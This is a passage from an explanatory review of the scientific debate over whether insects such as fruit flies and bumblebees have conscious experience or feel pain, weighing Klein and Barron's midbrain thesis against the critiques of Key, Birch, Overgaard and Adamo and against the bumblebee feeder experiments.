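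Klein and Barron welcomed the suggestion. It would explain why damage to the cortex harms people so seriously, without ruling out experience in animals without one. But it would weaken their case, because if the function has moved, studies of humans can no longer show that the midbrain is sufficient for it. The evidence would have to come from animals that still depend on the older structures, which can't report what they feel. Klein and Barron therefore recommend comparing how the brains of many different vertebrates work.

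*Phenomenal interface theory* holds that the cortex can model the consequences of actions further ahead in space and time, but that even very elaborate cortical activity remains unconscious unless its information enters the phenomenal interface, the more basic process that brings senses, needs and learned values together. Testing this would require disconnecting a working cortex from the structures below it, rather than removing it, and finding out whether the person still experienced anything.

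### Key's requirement for two forward models

The second premise is that the insect brain does the same work as the vertebrate midbrain. Key thinks this is the wrong comparison because, in his view, the midbrain's work is unconscious. In his 2016 commentary, he proposed looking instead for "observer" networks, which monitor how the brain processes sensory signals, and for circuits that summarise detailed visual information.

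Klein and Barron replied that an observer network sounds too much like a second brain watching the first. They added that if Key meant only statistical summaries and feedback loops, insects have both.

Key and colleagues made the requirement more precise in 2021. They argue that a brain can experience a stimulus only if it is aware of its own processing of that stimulus, and that this takes predictions from forward models. A forward model is a neural circuit that predicts the output of another process from a copy of its input. For pain, the arrangement works like this:

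1. A sensory pathway receives a harmful stimulus, *S*, and produces a response, *R*.
2. A forward model outside the pathway receives a copy of *S* and predicts the response. Call the prediction *P*₁.
3. A comparator, a separate region, subtracts the prediction from the actual response. The error, *R* − *P*₁, goes back to the forward model and improves its later predictions. The prediction itself goes back to the pathway and helps to control it.
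4. A second forward model receives a copy of *S* along with information from the rest of the brain, and predicts the first model's prediction. Call this *P*₂. Another comparator computes *P*₁ − *P*₂, and the brain broadcasts *P*₂ widely.

Suppose a person touches a hot pan and the pathway responds with a strength of 8, but the first model predicted 6. The error is 2, so the model raises its next estimate. If the second model predicted that the first would predict 5, its error is 1, and it adjusts too.

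Key and colleagues require two models because one isn't enough for experience. The cerebellum uses forward models to control movement, yet people don't need a cerebellum to be conscious. A single model also makes more mistakes, because it ignores what is happening elsewhere in the brain. They present the two-model arrangement as necessary for experience but not sufficient. Even the second model's prediction is not conscious, and they don't specify what further step would make it so.

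Key and colleagues support this with evidence that disrupting the corresponding circuits in humans interferes with pain. The evidence suggests that people need these circuits, but not that every animal does. Key and colleagues say explicitly that an animal doesn't need a cortex to feel pain, but they infer the computation it does need from the human cortex. A critic can therefore object, as with the cortex, that other brains may produce experience differently.

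### What they find missing in the fruit fly

Key and colleagues looked for this arrangement in the fruit fly *Drosophila*. They began with larvae, whose brains are easier to trace because an early-stage larva has only about 2,000 neurons, compared with about 100,000 in an adult.

| Part of the nervous system | What it does | What Key and colleagues find missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve cord of the larva | Turns signals from the skin into a rolling escape | Parallel processing of the signal, an outside monitor and a comparator |
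| Mushroom bodies and their dopamine neurons | Link a smell with harm | A monitor outside the circuit that models the whole pathway |
| Fan-shaped body, part of the central complex | Helps adult flies avoid electric shocks | A full copy of its output going to a comparator |
| Lateral horn, part of the protocerebrum | Helps control innate and learned avoidance | A comparator for the signals it exchanges with other regions |

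The dopamine neurons come closest to meeting the requirement. They compare incoming signals of harm with the output of the mushroom bodies, and the difference serves as a teaching signal. Key and colleagues agree that the neurons make this comparison. But they argue that the neurons mix information about smell and harm, so their activity can't represent pain alone, and that they are part of the learning circuit instead of monitoring it from outside.

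The fan-shaped body matters because it belongs to the central complex, which Barron and Klein compare with the superior colliculus. In one experiment, flies could enter or avoid an electrified arm of a chamber. They avoided it less when researchers suppressed certain neurons in the fan-shaped body, and activating these neurons with light was enough to cause avoidance. Suppressing the neurons also weakened the flies' avoidance of a smell they had learned to associate with shock. Key and colleagues infer that the region controls movement and does not produce pain, since the flies avoid the smell even when there is no shock. But the region could do both, so this evidence alone doesn't rule out a role in pain.

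Their stronger argument, about the missing connections, depends on the quality of the available maps of the fly's brain. They acknowledge that what is known about the insect nervous system may be incomplete and that their model may be wrong. They say they have not proved that insects lack experience, but are defending this as the null hypothesis against people who claim to have enough evidence to reject it. They are less cautious in their abstract, where they conclude that fruit flies and insects with similar brains "cannot feel pain".

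The search also covered only the circuits that process harm. Even if a fly can't feel pain, it might have visual experience, which would be enough for the Barron–Klein thesis. In their 2025 paper, Klein and Barron describe what looks like forward modelling in insect vision and movement. Flies use a copy of the movement command to cancel the visual effects of their own turns, and some dragonfly neurons anticipate where a moving target will be. These examples don't show that insects have the second forward model Key and colleagues require, but a search limited to pain circuits couldn't have found one elsewhere.

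### Do insects need an integrated map?

Cruse and Schilling question the second premise for another reason. They accept that bees and ants are excellent navigators, but think separate, fairly simple memories can explain this. An ant can store the direction and distance to a feeding place and use what it sees nearby to guide its next movement, without combining these memories in a map. Cruse and Schilling see no evidence that insects can work out how arbitrary objects are arranged relative to each other, or that they integrate sensation and action in the way Klein and Barron's account requires.

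Klein and Barron's 2025 theory requires only a point of view and a link between what the insect perceives and what it needs, not a map. The central complex can maintain a heading even when the insect briefly loses sight of the landmark it was using. As the insect moves, nearby objects also shift more than distant ones, which lets it tell near from far. What the mushroom bodies have learned about an object influences whether the central complex steers towards or away from it.

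This answers the objection about maps, because an insect could do all of these things with the separate memories that Cruse and Schilling describe. The link between the mushroom bodies and the central complex is also some evidence that insects combine perception, value and action. But insects may lack the kind of simulation that Merker describes in vertebrates. If they do, his evidence can support the thesis about insects only if vertebrate experience depends on something more general that insects share.

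## When do facts about a brain justify attributing experience?

Insect brains resemble vertebrate brains in some ways and differ in others, so inferring experience from the similarities requires knowing which features of a brain matter for experience. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2020) describes three approaches. A theory-heavy approach takes a theory of human consciousness and applies it to animals. A theory-neutral approach compares animals with humans and tries to avoid relying on a theory. A theory-light approach, which Birch favours, assumes only that consciousness makes some mental tasks easier, and looks for evidence that animals perform those tasks.

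### Birch's objection to Barron and Klein

Birch calls the Barron–Klein argument theory-heavy because it applies Merker's theory to insects. He objects that the theory has too little support even in humans. The best evidence that people are conscious of something is that they say so, but Merker's case depends on people who can't say so. Långsjö and colleagues, for example, treated patients as conscious when they opened their eyes on command, but unconscious people sometimes respond to simple commands too. To conclude that the patients probably heard the command consciously, one has to argue by analogy with fully awake people, who would. Anyone who doubts such analogies has little reason to accept Merker's theory or to apply it to bees.

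Global workspace theory has better evidence. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to systems such as those for memory, planning and speech. Experimenters can show people a picture that they sometimes see and sometimes miss, ask whether they saw it, and compare their brain activity in the two cases. But no other animal has the full human network, and the theory doesn't settle how much of it consciousness requires. A creature without speech might still be conscious, but if any broadcasting were enough, very simple robots would be conscious too.

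Birch describes a "dilemma of demandingness" for theories of consciousness. If a theory sets a demanding condition for consciousness, the human evidence may be good, but other animals won't meet the condition. Many animals will meet an easier condition, but the human evidence for it will be weaker. Barron and Klein face this second problem of weaker human evidence. Their 2025 theory relies on the same kind of evidence, so the objection applies to it too.

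Doing without a theory is also difficult. The philosopher Michael Tye proposes that if an animal and a person react to an injury in the same way, we may infer that both feel pain, unless we have a reason to think the causes differ. But a rat's spinal cord can learn to avoid a harmful stimulus even when cut off from the brain. Most people would want to deny that the spinal cord feels pain, and to do that they need some idea of what it lacks. Tye doesn't think lacking a cortex rules out pain, but he defends this with the same reports about children with hydranencephaly that Merker used.

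### Looking for abilities that depend on awareness

Birch's theory-light approach rests on the "facilitation hypothesis" that consciously perceiving something makes it easier to use a cluster of mental abilities on it. He suggests three abilities that may belong to this cluster.

| Ability | Evidence in people | Evidence in bees |
|---|---|---|
| Trace conditioning (linking two events separated by a gap) | People learned to expect a puff of air one second after a tone only if they were aware of the timing | Honey bees linked a smell with sugar that came about five seconds later, but there is no evidence that they learned the interval |
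| Rapid reversal learning | When arrows that had predicted a target's position began to predict the opposite, people adjusted quickly only if they had consciously seen the arrows | Bees adjust quickly when experimenters swap the colours that mark nectar and no nectar |
| Learning across senses | Results conflict | Bumblebees that had learned to find food at a cross-shaped pattern of scent later preferred cross-shaped patterns they could see |

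Because a sceptic can reply that bees might do all this without experience, Birch proposes another test. In people, experimenters can prevent conscious perception by masking a stimulus, for instance by quickly following it with another. Masking seems to stop trace conditioning but leave simpler learning intact. If it also stopped the whole cluster of abilities in bees but spared simpler learning, Birch would count that as strong evidence of experience. In 2020 the relevant data did not exist, so he sided with neither camp.

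Such a result would be more informative than finding the abilities one at a time. But it could have another explanation. Masking might just weaken the signal in the bee's brain, and difficult tasks may need a stronger signal than easy ones.

### Can anyone measure an insect's experience?

In *Insect Consciousness* (2021), the neuroscientist Morten Overgaard argues that researchers don't yet know how to approach the question scientifically. They can measure human experience directly, by asking people about it, or indirectly, from their choices or brain activity. But they can tell whether an indirect measure tracks experience only by checking it against what people say. No one can do this with an insect, and a measure that works for human brains may not work for an insect's very different brain.

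Theories of consciousness don't settle whether insects are conscious, because they disagree about what experience requires. If it requires particular structures found in human brains, insects probably aren't conscious. If very different structures can produce the same mental state, which philosophers call multiple realization, they may well be. Overgaard's own model allows multiple realization. It ties consciousness to information that is available for action, and on that model he considers insect consciousness "very likely". But he thinks it hopeless to look for the answer by studying insects alone, before anyone understands how experience relates to physical structure in general.

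This is also a problem for Birch's tests. As Overgaard points out, they make sense only if multiple realization is true. Someone who thinks that experience requires a cortex won't change their mind because a bee learns quickly.

Klein and Barron agree that no theory of consciousness has consensus support, but they think this makes it more important to develop one. In *Phenomenal interface theory*, they accept that researchers without a theory can still gather behavioural signs to judge whether a group of animals is conscious. But they say this approach "will always feel wanting" without an account of how and why the animals are conscious. Behavioural signs are also hard to interpret in animals with hard bodies and short lives. These are good reasons to look for a mechanism, but they aren't evidence that Klein and Barron have found the right one.

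### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence is this uncertain, conclusions depend heavily on starting assumptions. Many critics prefer to explain insect behavior without mentioning experience, and place the burden of proof on those who disagree. Key has compared people who believe that fish feel pain to believers in Bertrand Russell's teapot, an imaginary teapot in space that nobody can show isn't there.

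Klein and Barron suspect that such critics rely on something like Morgan's Canon, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan's rule that one shouldn't explain an animal's behaviour by a "higher" mental process if a "lower" one will do. If a dog opens a gate, for example, one should consider whether it learned by trial and error before concluding that it understands latches.

Klein and Barron reply that Morgan's canon, the rule against explaining behavior by a higher mental process when a lower one would do, counts against insect experience only if experience is a higher process. They think experience is evolutionarily old and widespread, so they say that assuming it is a higher process begs the question. They also point out that Morgan later revised the rule to allow appeals to higher processes when there is independent evidence that the animal has them. They say their comparison of brains provides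 such evidence.

Klein and Barron are right that Morgan's Canon can't settle whether experience is a higher or lower capacity. But their comparison is independent evidence of experience only if the midbrain functions they describe are enough for it, which the critics deny. A critic can also drop the ranking and argue that if a circuit fully explains what a bee does, there is no need to add experience. Klein and Barron could answer that they aren't adding anything, since on their view the right kind of processing is the experience.

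*Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni, 2025) proposes starting instead from the assumption that many animals, including distant relatives of humans, have forms of consciousness suited to their own bodies and surroundings. This may lead researchers to ask better questions about animals that can't speak. But neither this assumption nor its opposite changes how likely any particular insect is to be conscious.

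### The cost of extra neurons

Adamo's evolutionary argument gives a reason to expect that insects don't feel anything. In her 2016 commentary, Adamo argued that the extra neurons needed for experience would be a proportionately greater expense for an insect than for a mammal, so natural selection might be less likely to favour them. Her 2019 paper, about pain in particular, develops the argument:

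1. Feeling pain requires some neurons and connections beyond those needed to detect and respond to harm.
2. Neurons use a lot of energy, and each extra one is a larger share of a small brain.
3. Robots show that fairly simple circuits can produce similar behaviour without feeling.
4. If insects can get the same benefits from a cheaper circuit, selection should favour that circuit.

To show how much of a burden pain could be for a small brain, Adamo supposes that feeling it takes only 100 extra neurons. These would add 0.1% to the number of neurons in a fruit fly's brain, but only about a ten-millionth of 1% to the number in a human's. Adamo suspects that 100 is too few, because a lobster uses about 30 neurons just to maintain two rhythms in its gut. An insect could need fewer extra neurons if it used the same ones for several tasks, but she argues that pain would still be a burden, since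 those neurons would still need connections and might do each task less well.

The argument shows that each neuron must bring a larger benefit to an insect than to a human, but not that the benefit of pain would be too small. An increase of 0.1% is small, and in a honey bee, whose brain is larger, it would be closer to 0.01%. Selection could still favour feeling pain if the benefits to the animal even slightly outweighed the disadvantages.

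Adamo's first step is also open to dispute. Experience would take extra resources if it were added to the processing that controls behaviour. But Klein and Barron identify experience with the process that integrates an animal's senses and needs. On their view, an insect that already uses this process to find food would need no extra resources to feel something. Adamo therefore needs evidence that pain requires more than the circuits insects already use.

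### Do insects have a pain network?

Her evidence comes from humans. Detecting damage, which biologists call nociception, isn't the same as feeling pain. When a person's spinal cord is completely severed, an electric shock to the foot can still bend the ankle, but the person doesn't feel it.

In one set of experiments, researchers applied laser pulses to patients with electrodes in their brains and asked them to move as soon as they felt pain. Some areas involved in processing the stimulus, including the amygdala, became active more than 120 milliseconds before the earliest movement, apparently too soon for the patients to have felt anything. The patients felt pain when a wider network became active, combining information about the stimulus with emotion and memory.

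Adamo finds little sign of such a network in insects. The mushroom bodies and the central complex seem to process information about harm largely in parallel, with no direct connections between the mushroom bodies and the fan-shaped body, which is part of the central complex. Both regions also have few output neurons, which limits what they can pass on. A honey bee's mushroom bodies contain about 170,000 internal neurons but only a few hundred that carry signals out.

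She adds that some insects walk on injured legs or keep feeding while another animal eats them. An animal that has received shocks it can't escape may later fail to avoid shocks it could escape. Researchers have used this learned helplessness in dogs as a model of depression. A cockroach leg attached to a cluster of about 1,000 neurons, without a brain, shows something similar, but it is hard to believe that the leg is depressed.

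These examples show how easily behaviour can mislead, but they are weaker evidence that an intact insect feels nothing, because the brain may do more than the leg can. Mammals also suppress pain when something else, such as a fight, is more urgent, so an animal that ignores an injury may still be able to feel pain at other times.

The evidence about connections is more direct, but Adamo acknowledges that it is incomplete. The mushroom bodies and central complex are linked indirectly, and both connect with a part of the protocerebrum that researchers don't understand well. Klein and Barron, by contrast, treat the two regions as a single working system. Nobody knows how much information has to pass between regions for an animal to feel pain. As Adamo says, human studies don't reveal the smallest circuit that could produce pain. She concludes that insects are unlikely to feel pain, but doesn't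 rule out a modest experience very different from ours.

### What would pain be good for?

Feeling pain may help an animal compare things that have little in common. The physiologist Michel Cabanac suggested that pleasure and discomfort serve as a common currency for such comparisons. In one of his experiments, thirsty rats had to go through a tunnel to reach a drink. They drank more when the tunnel was warmer and more when the drink was sweeter, and the two effects combined regularly enough for the researchers to predict how much a rat would drink at a new combination of temperature and sweetness. Cabanac concluded that the rats were weighing how good the sweetness felt against how bad the cold felt.

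Adamo replies that robots can make such choices too. One robot, programmed both to feed and to survive, normally accepted poor food but refused it when there were signs of a predator. A robotic rat with programmed "discomfort" at being wet learned to escape a water maze, as real rats do.

In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) answer a similar argument by asking why it should count against insects more than against other animals, since the robotic rat doesn't show that real rats feel nothing. They add that engineering and evolution produce their results in different ways, so a machine that recognises faces doesn't show that people recognise them without consciously seeing them.

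Natural selection also can't favour experience unless experience affects what animals do, as Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) argue in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*. If pain evolved because it teaches animals to avoid danger, an animal that couldn't feel pain should be worse at learning to do so. Chittka and colleagues add that if insects can learn, avoid danger and solve problems flexibly without experience, it is hard to explain why humans need experience to do the same.

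These replies show that the robots don't settle whether insects feel anything, but they don't show that insects do. More than one way of weighing food against danger may have evolved, and only some of them may involve feeling.

### Bumblebees at heated feeders

It is easier to test whether insects weigh food against harm at all. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) tested 41 bees from eight colonies, one at a time, in an arena with four feeders. Two feeders always contained a 40% sugar solution. The other two contained 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. Pink and yellow markers distinguished the two pairs.

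At first all the feeders were at room temperature, and the bees preferred the 40% sugar solution to anything weaker. The researchers then heated two feeders containing 40% sugar to 55 °C, hot enough to harm a bee. When the cool feeders also contained 40% sugar, the bees' use of the heated pair fell from half of all feeds to 30%. When the cool feeders contained less sugar, the bees avoided the heated pair less. The sugar in the cool feeders affected the bees' choices more strongly once the other pair was hot (*P* = 0.039).

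The bees also seemed to choose from memory. They landed without feeding an average of 2.45 times on their first trip but only 1.09 times on their last, which suggests they had learned to recognise the feeders by colour or position. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) describes a follow-up in which ten bees still landed in the same pattern when the feeders were empty during the test.

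This is good evidence that a bee's response to harm isn't a fixed reflex and that its brain takes the available food into account. But the statistical support for the trade-off is modest, and every bee met the heated feeders second, after it had practice. Brown and Birch note that other researchers have not directly or extensively repeated some experiments in this field, and advise against relying too much on any one experiment.

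Even a reliable trade-off might not involve feeling. The nematode *C. elegans*, with only 302 neurons, will cross a harmful copper barrier more readily if the smell of food beyond it is stronger, the barrier is weaker or the worm is hungry. If the worm can do this without experience, perhaps the bee can too. Brown and Birch answer that researchers should compare how the two animals make the trade-off instead of giving up the test. A choice based on remembered colours, for instance, may require more than a response to two chemicals that are both present.

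More importantly, nobody seems to have tested whether people need to be conscious to make such trade-offs. In an earlier commentary on crustaceans, Brown suggested that pain might even make the trade-offs harder, because it grabs attention and leaves less for other needs. Gibbons and colleagues say only that their result is consistent with a capacity for pain and "is not a formal proof".

### Where opinion stands

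Scientists have nevertheless become more willing to take insect experience seriously. According to Klein and Barron, the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness of 2012 recognised consciousness in all mammals and birds, and allowed that many other animals, such as octopuses, might be conscious. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness of 2024 recognised a "realistic possibility" of consciousness in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects.

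In their 2025 review, Chittka and colleagues conclude that there is "an increasing probability", but no certainty, that insects have some form of experience. Their many kinds of evidence include bumblebees repeatedly rolling small balls without any reward, which looks like play. Bumblebees that get an unexpected drop of sugar water also more readily approach a colour halfway between one that has signalled food and one that hasn't, as if they had become more optimistic.

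Such findings can be interpreted in other ways. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* (Baracchi, Lihoreau and Giurfa, 2017) suggests that the sugar simply makes the bees more motivated to feed. Chittka and colleagues reply that motivation is itself a mental state, and cite a later experiment whose results were better explained by a change in how bees judge the colour. But a bee could be more motivated to feed, or judge a colour differently, without feeling anything. More results of this kind strengthen the case for insect experience only if at least some of them are more likely in an animal that has experiences than in one that doesn't.

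The claim that experience is a realistic possibility is also much weaker than the claim that researchers have found it. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that bees feel pain can consider it a realistic possibility and still think that they probably don't. Adamo's view that insect pain is unlikely is therefore compatible with the New York Declaration, as long as she doesn't consider the chance negligible.

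Gibbons and colleagues treat the possibility of insect suffering as a reason for caution, and want laboratories and conservationists to take it seriously before anyone has proved that insects suffer. Birch also favours proportionate precautions, but says that nobody yet has a clear idea of what those would be for a bee.
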